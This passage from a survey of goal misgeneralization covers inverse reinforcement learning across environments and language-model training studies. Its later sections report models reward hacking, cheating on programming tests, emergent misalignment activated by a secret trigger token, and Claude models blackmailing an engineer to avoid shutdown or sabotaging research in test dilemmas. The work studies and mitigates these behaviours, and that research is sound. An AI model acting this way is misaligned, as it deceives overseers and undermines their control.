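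The method then runs two statistical tests for each feature of the first image. The first checks whether the feature depends on some variable in the starting state, and the second checks whether the expert's actions over the next few steps depend on that same variable. If no variable passes both tests, the method hides the feature from the learner. It hides the brake light, which no longer depends on anything in the starting state, but keeps a pedestrian's position in the image, which passes both tests.

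Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings and under certain assumptions, the method will almost never hide a feature that the expert uses. One assumption is that the expert follows the same rules throughout an episode, so what the program learns from the first step also applies later. They also prove that setting the starting state never makes the method worse at finding misleading features, and in some systems lets the method find some it would otherwise miss.

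The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. In each, a mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action. Learners that used the method did much better than ordinary imitators in both tasks. On the pole task, they did nearly as well as learners whose images had the mark covered by hand. They fell further short of those learners on the arm task, probably because the program had not fully separated the mark from the rest of the image.

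The expert has to demonstrate the task from the chosen starting states. The method then identifies which observations caused the expert's actions, not which feature a reward was for, so it doesn't directly solve the problem in CoinRun.

How much choosing the starting state helps an agent that learns from rewards depends on what the designer can set. In Key2Door, starting the agent beside the door without the key supplies the missing case. In CoinRun, if the designer can set only the character's position, the coin will still be at the end of the level. If the starting state also includes the coin's position, the designer can move the coin by choosing that state and may not need to change the generator.

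## Whether several environments reveal the reward behind behaviour

To check which goal a trained agent learned, a designer can watch what it does and ask which reward would explain its behaviour, since the designer can't simply look up the goal in the agent's network. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly use it to infer what people want from their behaviour, and they call whoever they are watching the expert.

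An observer who sees only an expert's actions has less information than an agent in training, which also sees its rewards. Even with those rewards, an agent in ordinary CoinRun levels can't tell whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end of the level. But the observer may be able to put the expert in a different environment and watch again.

### Many rewards fit one maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes the shortest route to a square x from anywhere in a maze. Its behaviour in this maze fits two explanations. Perhaps x has a large reward and the other squares have none. Or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't make the route to x longer.

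When the walls are moved, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If the agent stays where it arrives and its discount factor is 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

Observing an agent in more environments cannot remove all of the ambiguity. An agent that values every square equally may do anything, so no behaviour rules out a constant reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares also produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the scale and the starting point differ. Amin and Singh consider these differences superficial and concentrate on the ambiguity that another environment can remove, such as the doubt about y.

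Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that one environment can leave such ambiguity even if the observer gets unlimited feedback there. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights w. A demonstration, a correction, an emergency stop or a direct comparison then all provide evidence of the same form, that some trajectory A is at least as good as another trajectory B:

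w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

Φ lists the discounted total of each feature in a trajectory. Evidence from one environment constrains the reward weights w only along the differences Φ(A) − Φ(B) between trajectories A and B that are possible there. If a second environment allows a difference that is not a linear combination of these, its evidence rules out some wrong reward that fits all the evidence from the first.

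In CoinRun, the two features can be the coin and the end of the level, where the coin ordinarily lies. In ordinary levels, every trajectory contains equal amounts of both, so the difference between any two trajectories' feature counts is a multiple of (1, 1). The evidence therefore shows only that the sum of the two weights is positive. A level with the coin halfway along allows a comparison between a trajectory that takes the coin and one that only reaches the end. Levels with the coin at various distances would narrow down the ratio of the weights, as the distances to x and y did in the maze.

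### Small changes in the rules

An observer often wants to know the reward in order to predict or produce good behaviour in another environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment can fail for this purpose even when the new environment is almost the same.

Suppose a lever opens a left door half the time and a right door otherwise, and the expert doesn't care which. An observer could infer a reward of 0 for both doors. A reward of 1,000 for the left door and −1,000 for the right fits just as well, since the average is still 0 and only the average affects whether the expert pulls the lever. But if the mechanism changes so that the left door opens 51% of the time, pulling the lever is worth 20 on average under the second reward. With larger numbers it could be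 worth any amount, positive or negative.

The same holds wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change. If the reward can depend on the outcome, the old behaviour does not limit the action's expected reward under the new probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can then be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows. They prove this for all three standard expert models they study, and prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

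This is a worst case, and an observer who prefers simple explanations would never choose 1,000 and −1,000. The other results in this section also limit the problem by assuming a simpler reward, which depends only on the state or on the state and action.

### An experimenter who can change the rules

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who has complete control over where each action leads within a fixed set of states. Their algorithm needs only two actions. For example, an animal could be in any of four rooms: one with cheese, one with a dish, a bare corner room and an empty room. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rooms are worth 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to the animal, but the experimenter doesn't know these values.

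1. The experimenter pairs the cheese room with the corner room and the dish room with the empty room. In each room, one action keeps the animal where it is and the other takes it to the paired room. The animal chooses the cheese over the corner and the dish over the empty room.
2. The experimenter pairs the two winners with each other, and the two losers. The cheese room turns out to be the best and the empty room the worst.
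3. In the dish room and the corner room, the animal can now stay or take a gamble. The gamble leads to the cheese room with probability p and otherwise to the empty room, and the animal remains there for good.

In the corner room, the animal gambles when p is 0.5, so the corner is worth less than 0.5. It stays when p is 0.25 and gambles when p is 0.375, so the corner is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. Each experiment halves the range, and after seven the experimenter knows the value to within 0.01. The same seven experiments, with different values of p in the dish room, can measure that room too.

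That makes nine experiments for four rooms. For 1,000 rooms, the experimenter would need at most ten experiments to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to measure all the others. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states divided by the permitted error. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the method recovers the agent's reward as precisely as the experimenter likes, apart from its scale and starting point.

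The example works because the cheese and the corner are in different rooms. If the only cheese were in the corner, the algorithm would measure that room's value very accurately but would not show how much of it came from the cheese. Controlling where actions lead therefore cannot separate two features unless the set of states includes one with the first feature but not the second, such as a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along.

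### Choosing from a fixed set of mazes

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed set of environments, because many experimenters can move walls but few can send an animal from any room to any other. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, and the experimenter wants to rule out as many as possible with few experiments.

For each available environment, the greedy algorithm calculates how many rewards it would rule out if the agent behaved in the least informative way. It watches the agent in the environment where this number is highest, then repeats the process. If the best possible plan can guarantee a certain result with n experiments, the greedy algorithm needs at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of that result, where V is the volume of all the rewards considered at the start. When ε is 1% of V, this limit is about 4.6 times the number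 of experiments in the best plan.

They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in grid mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw what the agent would do from every square. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated reward of any square was more than 5, even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm, this error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The greedy algorithm needed 16 mazes to reach 0.97.

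### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for two environments to reveal the reward. The expert in the paper values variety as well as reward, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The exact probabilities give information about how much better one action is than another.

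If the expert's policy in one environment is π, the rewards that explain it are those of the form:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight the expert gives to variety, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum is over all next states. The function v can assign any number to each state, so one environment leaves one free number per state.

A second environment with the same reward gives a second formula for r, with its own policy, transition probabilities and v. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action. A grid of 100 squares with four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the expert's behaviour, so the equations can determine at most 199 of the unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to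 that constant, if and only if 199 of the equations are independent. For S states, the required number is 2S − 1.

Watching the expert twice in the same environment fails this test because any v that works for one copy works for the other. But the environments don't have to differ much. In one experiment, the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in the first grid and 0.2 in the second, and that difference was enough to recover the reward. In practice, an observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can make the equations look independent when they aren't.

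### Features the expert can't influence

Rolland and colleagues also prove that the observer can't fully recover the reward from any number of environments if the state includes an exogenous variable. The next value of such a variable, like the weather, depends only on its current value, not on the expert's actions or anything else in the state.

Suppose the expert gets a bonus of 5 whenever the wind blows from the north. It can't control the wind, so it collects the same bonuses whatever it does and behaves as it would without them. The observer can therefore add a separate constant to the rewards for each wind direction without changing the expert's behaviour.

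The position of the coin in CoinRun is exogenous too, so an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it likes the coin to be halfway along the level. But the designer wants to know whether the agent would rather take that coin or run to the end. The agent's actions determine which of these happens, and adding a constant to every reward in the level doesn't affect the choice. An observer can therefore learn this preference from behaviour, as long as they see levels with the coin in new places.

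The unknown constants would matter if someone later gave the agent a way to push the coin. Its actions would then affect the coin's position, and an agent that preferred coins halfway along the level would start pushing them there. An observer who had only seen levels without the push could not have predicted this.

An observer can often predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid with four wind directions. Once the observer had watched four experts, each in an environment with its own mix of winds, watching more experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the best policy for a mix of winds that none of the experts had faced.

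Knowing the relevant features also helps. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, the firm's decisions don't affect productivity, and only 552 of the 799 required equations were independent. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment. This let them recover the reward exactly, because the three quantities don't always vary together in the model, unlike the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

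### Choosing environments by regret

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses a form of regret to choose environments, much as the programs in the previous section did to choose training levels. The observer assigns a probability to each plausible reward. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across these rewards. It then watches the expert in the environment where the policy it found has the highest average regret.

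Suppose the observer thinks a CoinRun agent is equally likely to want the coin or the end of the level. An ordinary level produces no regret, since running to the end satisfies both goals. In a level with the coin on a ledge, even the best guess is wrong half the time, so the observer would choose that level.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method in a maze with three goals and several patches of lava. An expert that always starts in the same place in the same maze visits only the nearest goal. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the observer had found all three goals and most of the lava. With three random mazes, it missed some goals, partly because some mazes had no open route to any goal.

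They then used a version of the method designed for larger problems on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each observer saw 50 demonstrations. The table shows average performance in new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
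| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Several environments were clearly better than one for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but it made little difference whether the observer chose them carefully or at random. Careful choice mattered most in the maze, where random environments were hardly better than a single one. In Swimmer, the simplest form of imitation did best, so inferring a reward isn't always worthwhile.

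### Choosing environments by information

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) added a guarantee. Its observer measures how much the expert's policy in each environment would change if the reward were slightly different. An environment is informative if the policy there depends strongly on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The observer takes each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices, then always picks the most informative one.

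After this first phase, the guaranteed limit on the loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding more environments lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow later improvement. For an environment outside the available set, the limit includes a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the available environments. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. If every available CoinRun level has the coin at the end, the difference between rewarding the coin and rewarding the end is part of this term.

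In one test, Villin and colleagues gave observers 100 demonstrations in ten small random environments, some much more alike than others, and measured the largest loss in 1,000 new environments. This loss was 0.136 with their two-phase method, 0.165 with the regret-based method, 0.196 when the observer took the environments in turn throughout, and 0.244 when it used only one. Skipping the first phase of the two-phase method gave the lowest loss, 0.126, although the guarantee doesn't cover that version. When all ten environments revealed the same information, how the observer chose among them made no difference.

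The advantage was larger with a set of 100 mazes. An observer that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were useful because the expert in these experiments values variety and moves at random when nothing within reach is better than anything else, so its random movements show that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. An expert that broke ties in some fixed way would mislead the observer in the same maze.

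### Whether a trained network is a suitable expert

These methods assume an expert that acts nearly optimally for one fixed reward in every environment where the observer puts it. Some tolerate mistakes. Villin and colleagues show that their method's extra error is proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that using one common model of a noisy expert still leads to a good policy for the same environment if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

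In their experiments, Amin and Singh, Rolland and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues calculated the expert's policy separately for each environment from a known reward. A trained network, by contrast, keeps the same weights when the environment changes, so it will behave well in the new environment only if its old skills still work there.

The agents in the icy T-Maze went to the wrong goal because they had stopped tracking the signal. An observer who assumed that they were competent would wrongly infer that their reward was for reaching that goal. The CoinRun agent that ran through the permeable wall is a harder case, because no single reward fits both its actor and its critic.

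Other agents come closer to meeting the assumption. Brown and Young's mazes with two objects resemble the first stage of Amin and Singh's algorithm, in which the agent chooses between two rooms. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes chose consistently, so they seem to have had fairly stable preferences, at least among objects in a familiar kind of maze.

The later stage of the algorithm would be much harder with such a network. Choosing sensibly between a room and a gamble requires the odds, which a network that has never encountered the gamble hasn't learned. The experimenter could let it practise, but practice that includes rewards and further training may change the goal the experimenter is trying to measure. The most reliable tests for a trained network are probably those that need no new skills, such as putting the coin on the ground halfway along an otherwise ordinary level.

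## Whether an agent can learn the intended goal without separating data

When two goals fit the training data equally well, the learner keeps whatever preference it started with, which may be the one the designer wants. A learner that started with a preference for coins would collect them in new levels, even though nothing in training had shown it that coins matter.

On this view, missing cases are less of a problem than they seem, because the learner's built-in preferences or something the designer adds to training can decide between the goals that fit the data.

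### What learners do by default

When the training data leaves the choice of goal to the agent, it may not settle on one. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. A CoinRun agent might then take the coin in levels with one background and run past it in levels with another, so a few test levels could easily give the wrong impression of what it learned.

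A common guess is that the learner picks the simplest goal that fits. The online post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometric argument for this. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and a simple goal fixes fewer of them. In a network with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible networks and fixing two leaves a line, so training is more likely to land on the surface. In CoinRun, this would favour going to the end of the level over getting the coin. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

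*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks trained on data where several cues all give the right answer tend to rely on some cues before others, for example colour before orientation. Simple cues correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, much as the post supposes. In a set of face photographs, ethnicity was an easier cue to learn than age when both predicted the answer equally well.

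A preference for simple cues helps a designer who wants the agent to collect red objects, and hurts one who wants it to collect upright objects. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the preference as a form of compression. The learner looks for the rule that minimises this sum, measured in bits:

length of the rule + length of the data once the rule is known

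Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is wrong 1% of the time. Recording where the shortcut fails takes about 0.08 bits per example, so a learner that prefers the shortest total description will switch to the intended rule after about 6,200 examples. If the shortcut never fails in training, there are no failures to record, and the learner keeps the shortcut however much data it gets. The CoinRun agent is in this position if "go right" is the shorter rule.

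The misleading rule can also be more complicated than the intended one. Kasetty and colleagues find that limiting the data can then help, because the learner has too few examples to justify a longer rule.

Besides simplicity, a feature's size can affect whether a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), an image network relied more on the less reliable of two features when it covered more pixels. The six copies of the dish in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues probably had a similar effect. A CoinRun designer might therefore get a better result by drawing a bigger coin, but would have to know that the coin was the feature to enlarge.

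A designer who could predict a learner's preferences could at least plan around them. Brown and Young built a model to predict such preferences. Their agents mostly followed shape, whereas earlier ones had followed colour. The model summarises an agent's goals in a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. Its predictions were accurate, even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. But they fitted it to many agents trained in the same mazes, so a designer with a new kind of task would first have to collect similar data.

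### When the answer is always A

Language models start with far more knowledge than a maze agent, so their default choices might be better. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar tested this in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

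Many models learned to choose A. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. After training on shuffled options, the same model got 67% right. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although their rewards were also consistent with both goals.

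The training algorithm may explain part of this. It compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a model already solves nearly every problem, all its answers get the same reward and training hardly changes it. In the first stage of training, models also had to answer with a letter and no written working, which would have made the problems harder for weaker models. Neither explanation fits Llama's collapse very well, since Llama was good at these problems. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

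Some models learned a mixture of intended and unintended behavior. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could still solve the problems, but its choice of option no longer depended on the solution. A second language model judged that in 66% of its test answers, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had diverged in a similar way, since training never required them to agree.

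The smaller Qwen2.5 model also chose A more often on other subjects. Its rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77% on 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic. After 200 more training steps on shuffled mathematics questions, the model still chose A about 84% of the time on these other subjects in two of the three training runs.

### Removing a concept or requesting it

A designer can try to influence which goal a language model learns without adding new cases. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the scores of restaurant reviews, from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 2 or less. The model could learn to judge the reviewer's opinion, or mostly rely on whether the review mentioned ambiance.

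One remedy would be to stop the model from using the concept of ambiance while it learns. This is the idea of concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, h, and researchers can often match a concept to a direction v in the space of such lists. If v has length 1, they can remove the concept by replacing h with:

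h′ = h − (h · v)v

The new list has no component along v. If the model makes this replacement throughout fine-tuning, it has to fit the examples using the information that remains. The designer can leave the examples unchanged but has to know which concept to remove and find it inside the network. If the same direction also represented the reviewer's opinion, the replacement would remove that too.

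Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by adding an instruction to the training prompts that told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. They then tested the model without the instruction, on data where reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores instead of higher ones. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Instructions that named another concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

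In another of their experiments, the model learned to agree with a user's proposed solution to a mathematics problem and then solve the problem itself. The user was always right in training, so the examples fitted both "agree with correct solutions" and "agree with the user". Most instructions that told the model to assume the user was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. But the wording mattered a great deal, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

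### Why an instruction can stop a model from learning a trait

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions. Every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two features always occurred together. The model then used both in ordinary conversation.

They then trained it on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When tested without the instruction, the model almost always answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitalizing. The training answers were identical in both cases, so the instruction determined which behavior the model kept.

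Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Supervised training raises the probability of the given response, and for a simple choice between two languages, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.98 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.02. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model still learns them.

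To test this explanation, they first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Wichers and colleagues found further support in four of the five cases they examined, where instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

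The designer's description can be general. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't mention code. In another experiment, a secret marker in the prompt triggered the bad behaviour. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without naming the marker, largely stopped the marker from triggering that behaviour.

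### Traits that come back

A model can avoid a trait in ordinary use and still show it in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These models behaved well when given no instruction, but they gave misaligned answers to general questions after harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

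The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated that instruction with questions on other subjects, about 12% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own answers, compared with about 22% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

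These models resemble the agents that Dorn and colleagues describe, whose goals depended on small features of their surroundings. A designer who tests only ordinary prompts could conclude that a model has learned the intended goal even if the model pursues that goal only in some contexts.

The inoculation results described so far come from supervised training, in which the examples are fixed beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so an instruction to misbehave also changes the examples it learns from. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a model on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. They did six runs, each with a different instruction or none. The model learned to cheat in all six, and learned fastest when the instruction encouraged cheating. On two tests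 of wider misbehaviour, the worst results came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence either way, because each instruction was tested in only one run. Dubiński and colleagues cite more encouraging results from the AI company Anthropic, where inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its own reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the reasons

With inoculation, a designer tells the model what not to learn. The designer can also describe and explain the intended goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic after the company's Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

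The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and finally conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The table shows how often each resulting model misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

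| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas similar to the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, so it mainly improved scores on the tests.

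The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Most of this work used supervised training. To see whether the benefits would last through reinforcement learning, the researchers applied it to several versions of a smaller model. The versions first trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage.

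The models trained on the advice data learned from distinguishing cases, though in a different setting. The user in each conversation could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, so achieving the goal and behaving well called for different advice. The documents and stories come closer to supporting the view, since they worked partly by describing general principles and a character. But they also contained many examples of good behaviour, and the researchers say they don't know exactly which ingredients are necessary.

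They also don't expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. This limits how much a statement of values can help with CoinRun's problem, because the model may still learn a proxy goal if later training keeps rewarding it.

### Where the extra information comes from

Suppose two designers build identical CoinRun levels and use the same learning program, but one wants an agent that gets the coin and the other wants one that reaches the end. Both agents receive the same rewards. If the program produces a coin-seeking agent with probability q and an end-seeking one otherwise, the first designer succeeds with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. A stronger built-in preference for coins raises the first designer's chance of success and lowers the second's by the same amount.

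The two designers can get different agents only if they do something different. Let z be whatever each of them adds, such as an instruction or a document. With h for the agent's history, as before, and assuming that z doesn't change which histories are likely, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(R | h, z) / P(R′ | h, z) = [P(z | R) / P(z | R′)] × [P(R) / P(R′)]

The history still cancels, as the impossibility argument requires. The new ratio helps distinguish the goals because a designer who wants the agent to get the coin would write a different instruction from one who wants it to reach the end of the level. Similarly, Tan and colleagues produced two different models from the same set of Spanish answers in capitals by using two different instructions.

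These methods therefore don't escape the argument, which says only that exploration can't supply the missing information. They supply it in another way, and each asks something different of the designer and the model:

| Method | What the designer provides | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on built-in preferences | A choice of learner and of how features appear | A preference that happens to fit the intended goal |
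| Concept ablation | The unwanted concept and its location in the network | A separate representation of that concept |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | The ability to understand the description and act on it |
| Teaching reasons and values | An account of the intended behaviour | An understanding of the text that affects its own behaviour |

It isn't certain that the original CoinRun agent meets any of the conditions in the last three rows. It can't read, and it doesn't seem to represent the coin. A language model that played the game might favour the coin from the start, because people have written a lot about games in which players collect coins. That preference would also come from information outside the levels.

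Ablation and inoculation require the designer to have at least a rough idea of the proxy goal. A CoinRun designer who suspects that the agent will learn to run to the end can move the coin instead, so the two methods are more useful when a designer can name the unwanted feature but can't easily produce examples without it. A statement of values doesn't require the designer to foresee the proxy, which makes it attractive for a general assistant, but the designer has less control over how the model applies it. An agent could also avoid committing to one goal, like the prudent CoinRun agent that averaged two candidate rewards, but someone or something must first provide them.

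A designer who trains without cases that separate the intended goal from the features that accompany it still needs some for testing. Wichers and colleagues needed reviews that paired ambiance with low scores to confirm that their method worked. Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to keep such cases out of training. A model trained on situations close to the test can pass it without improving elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect.
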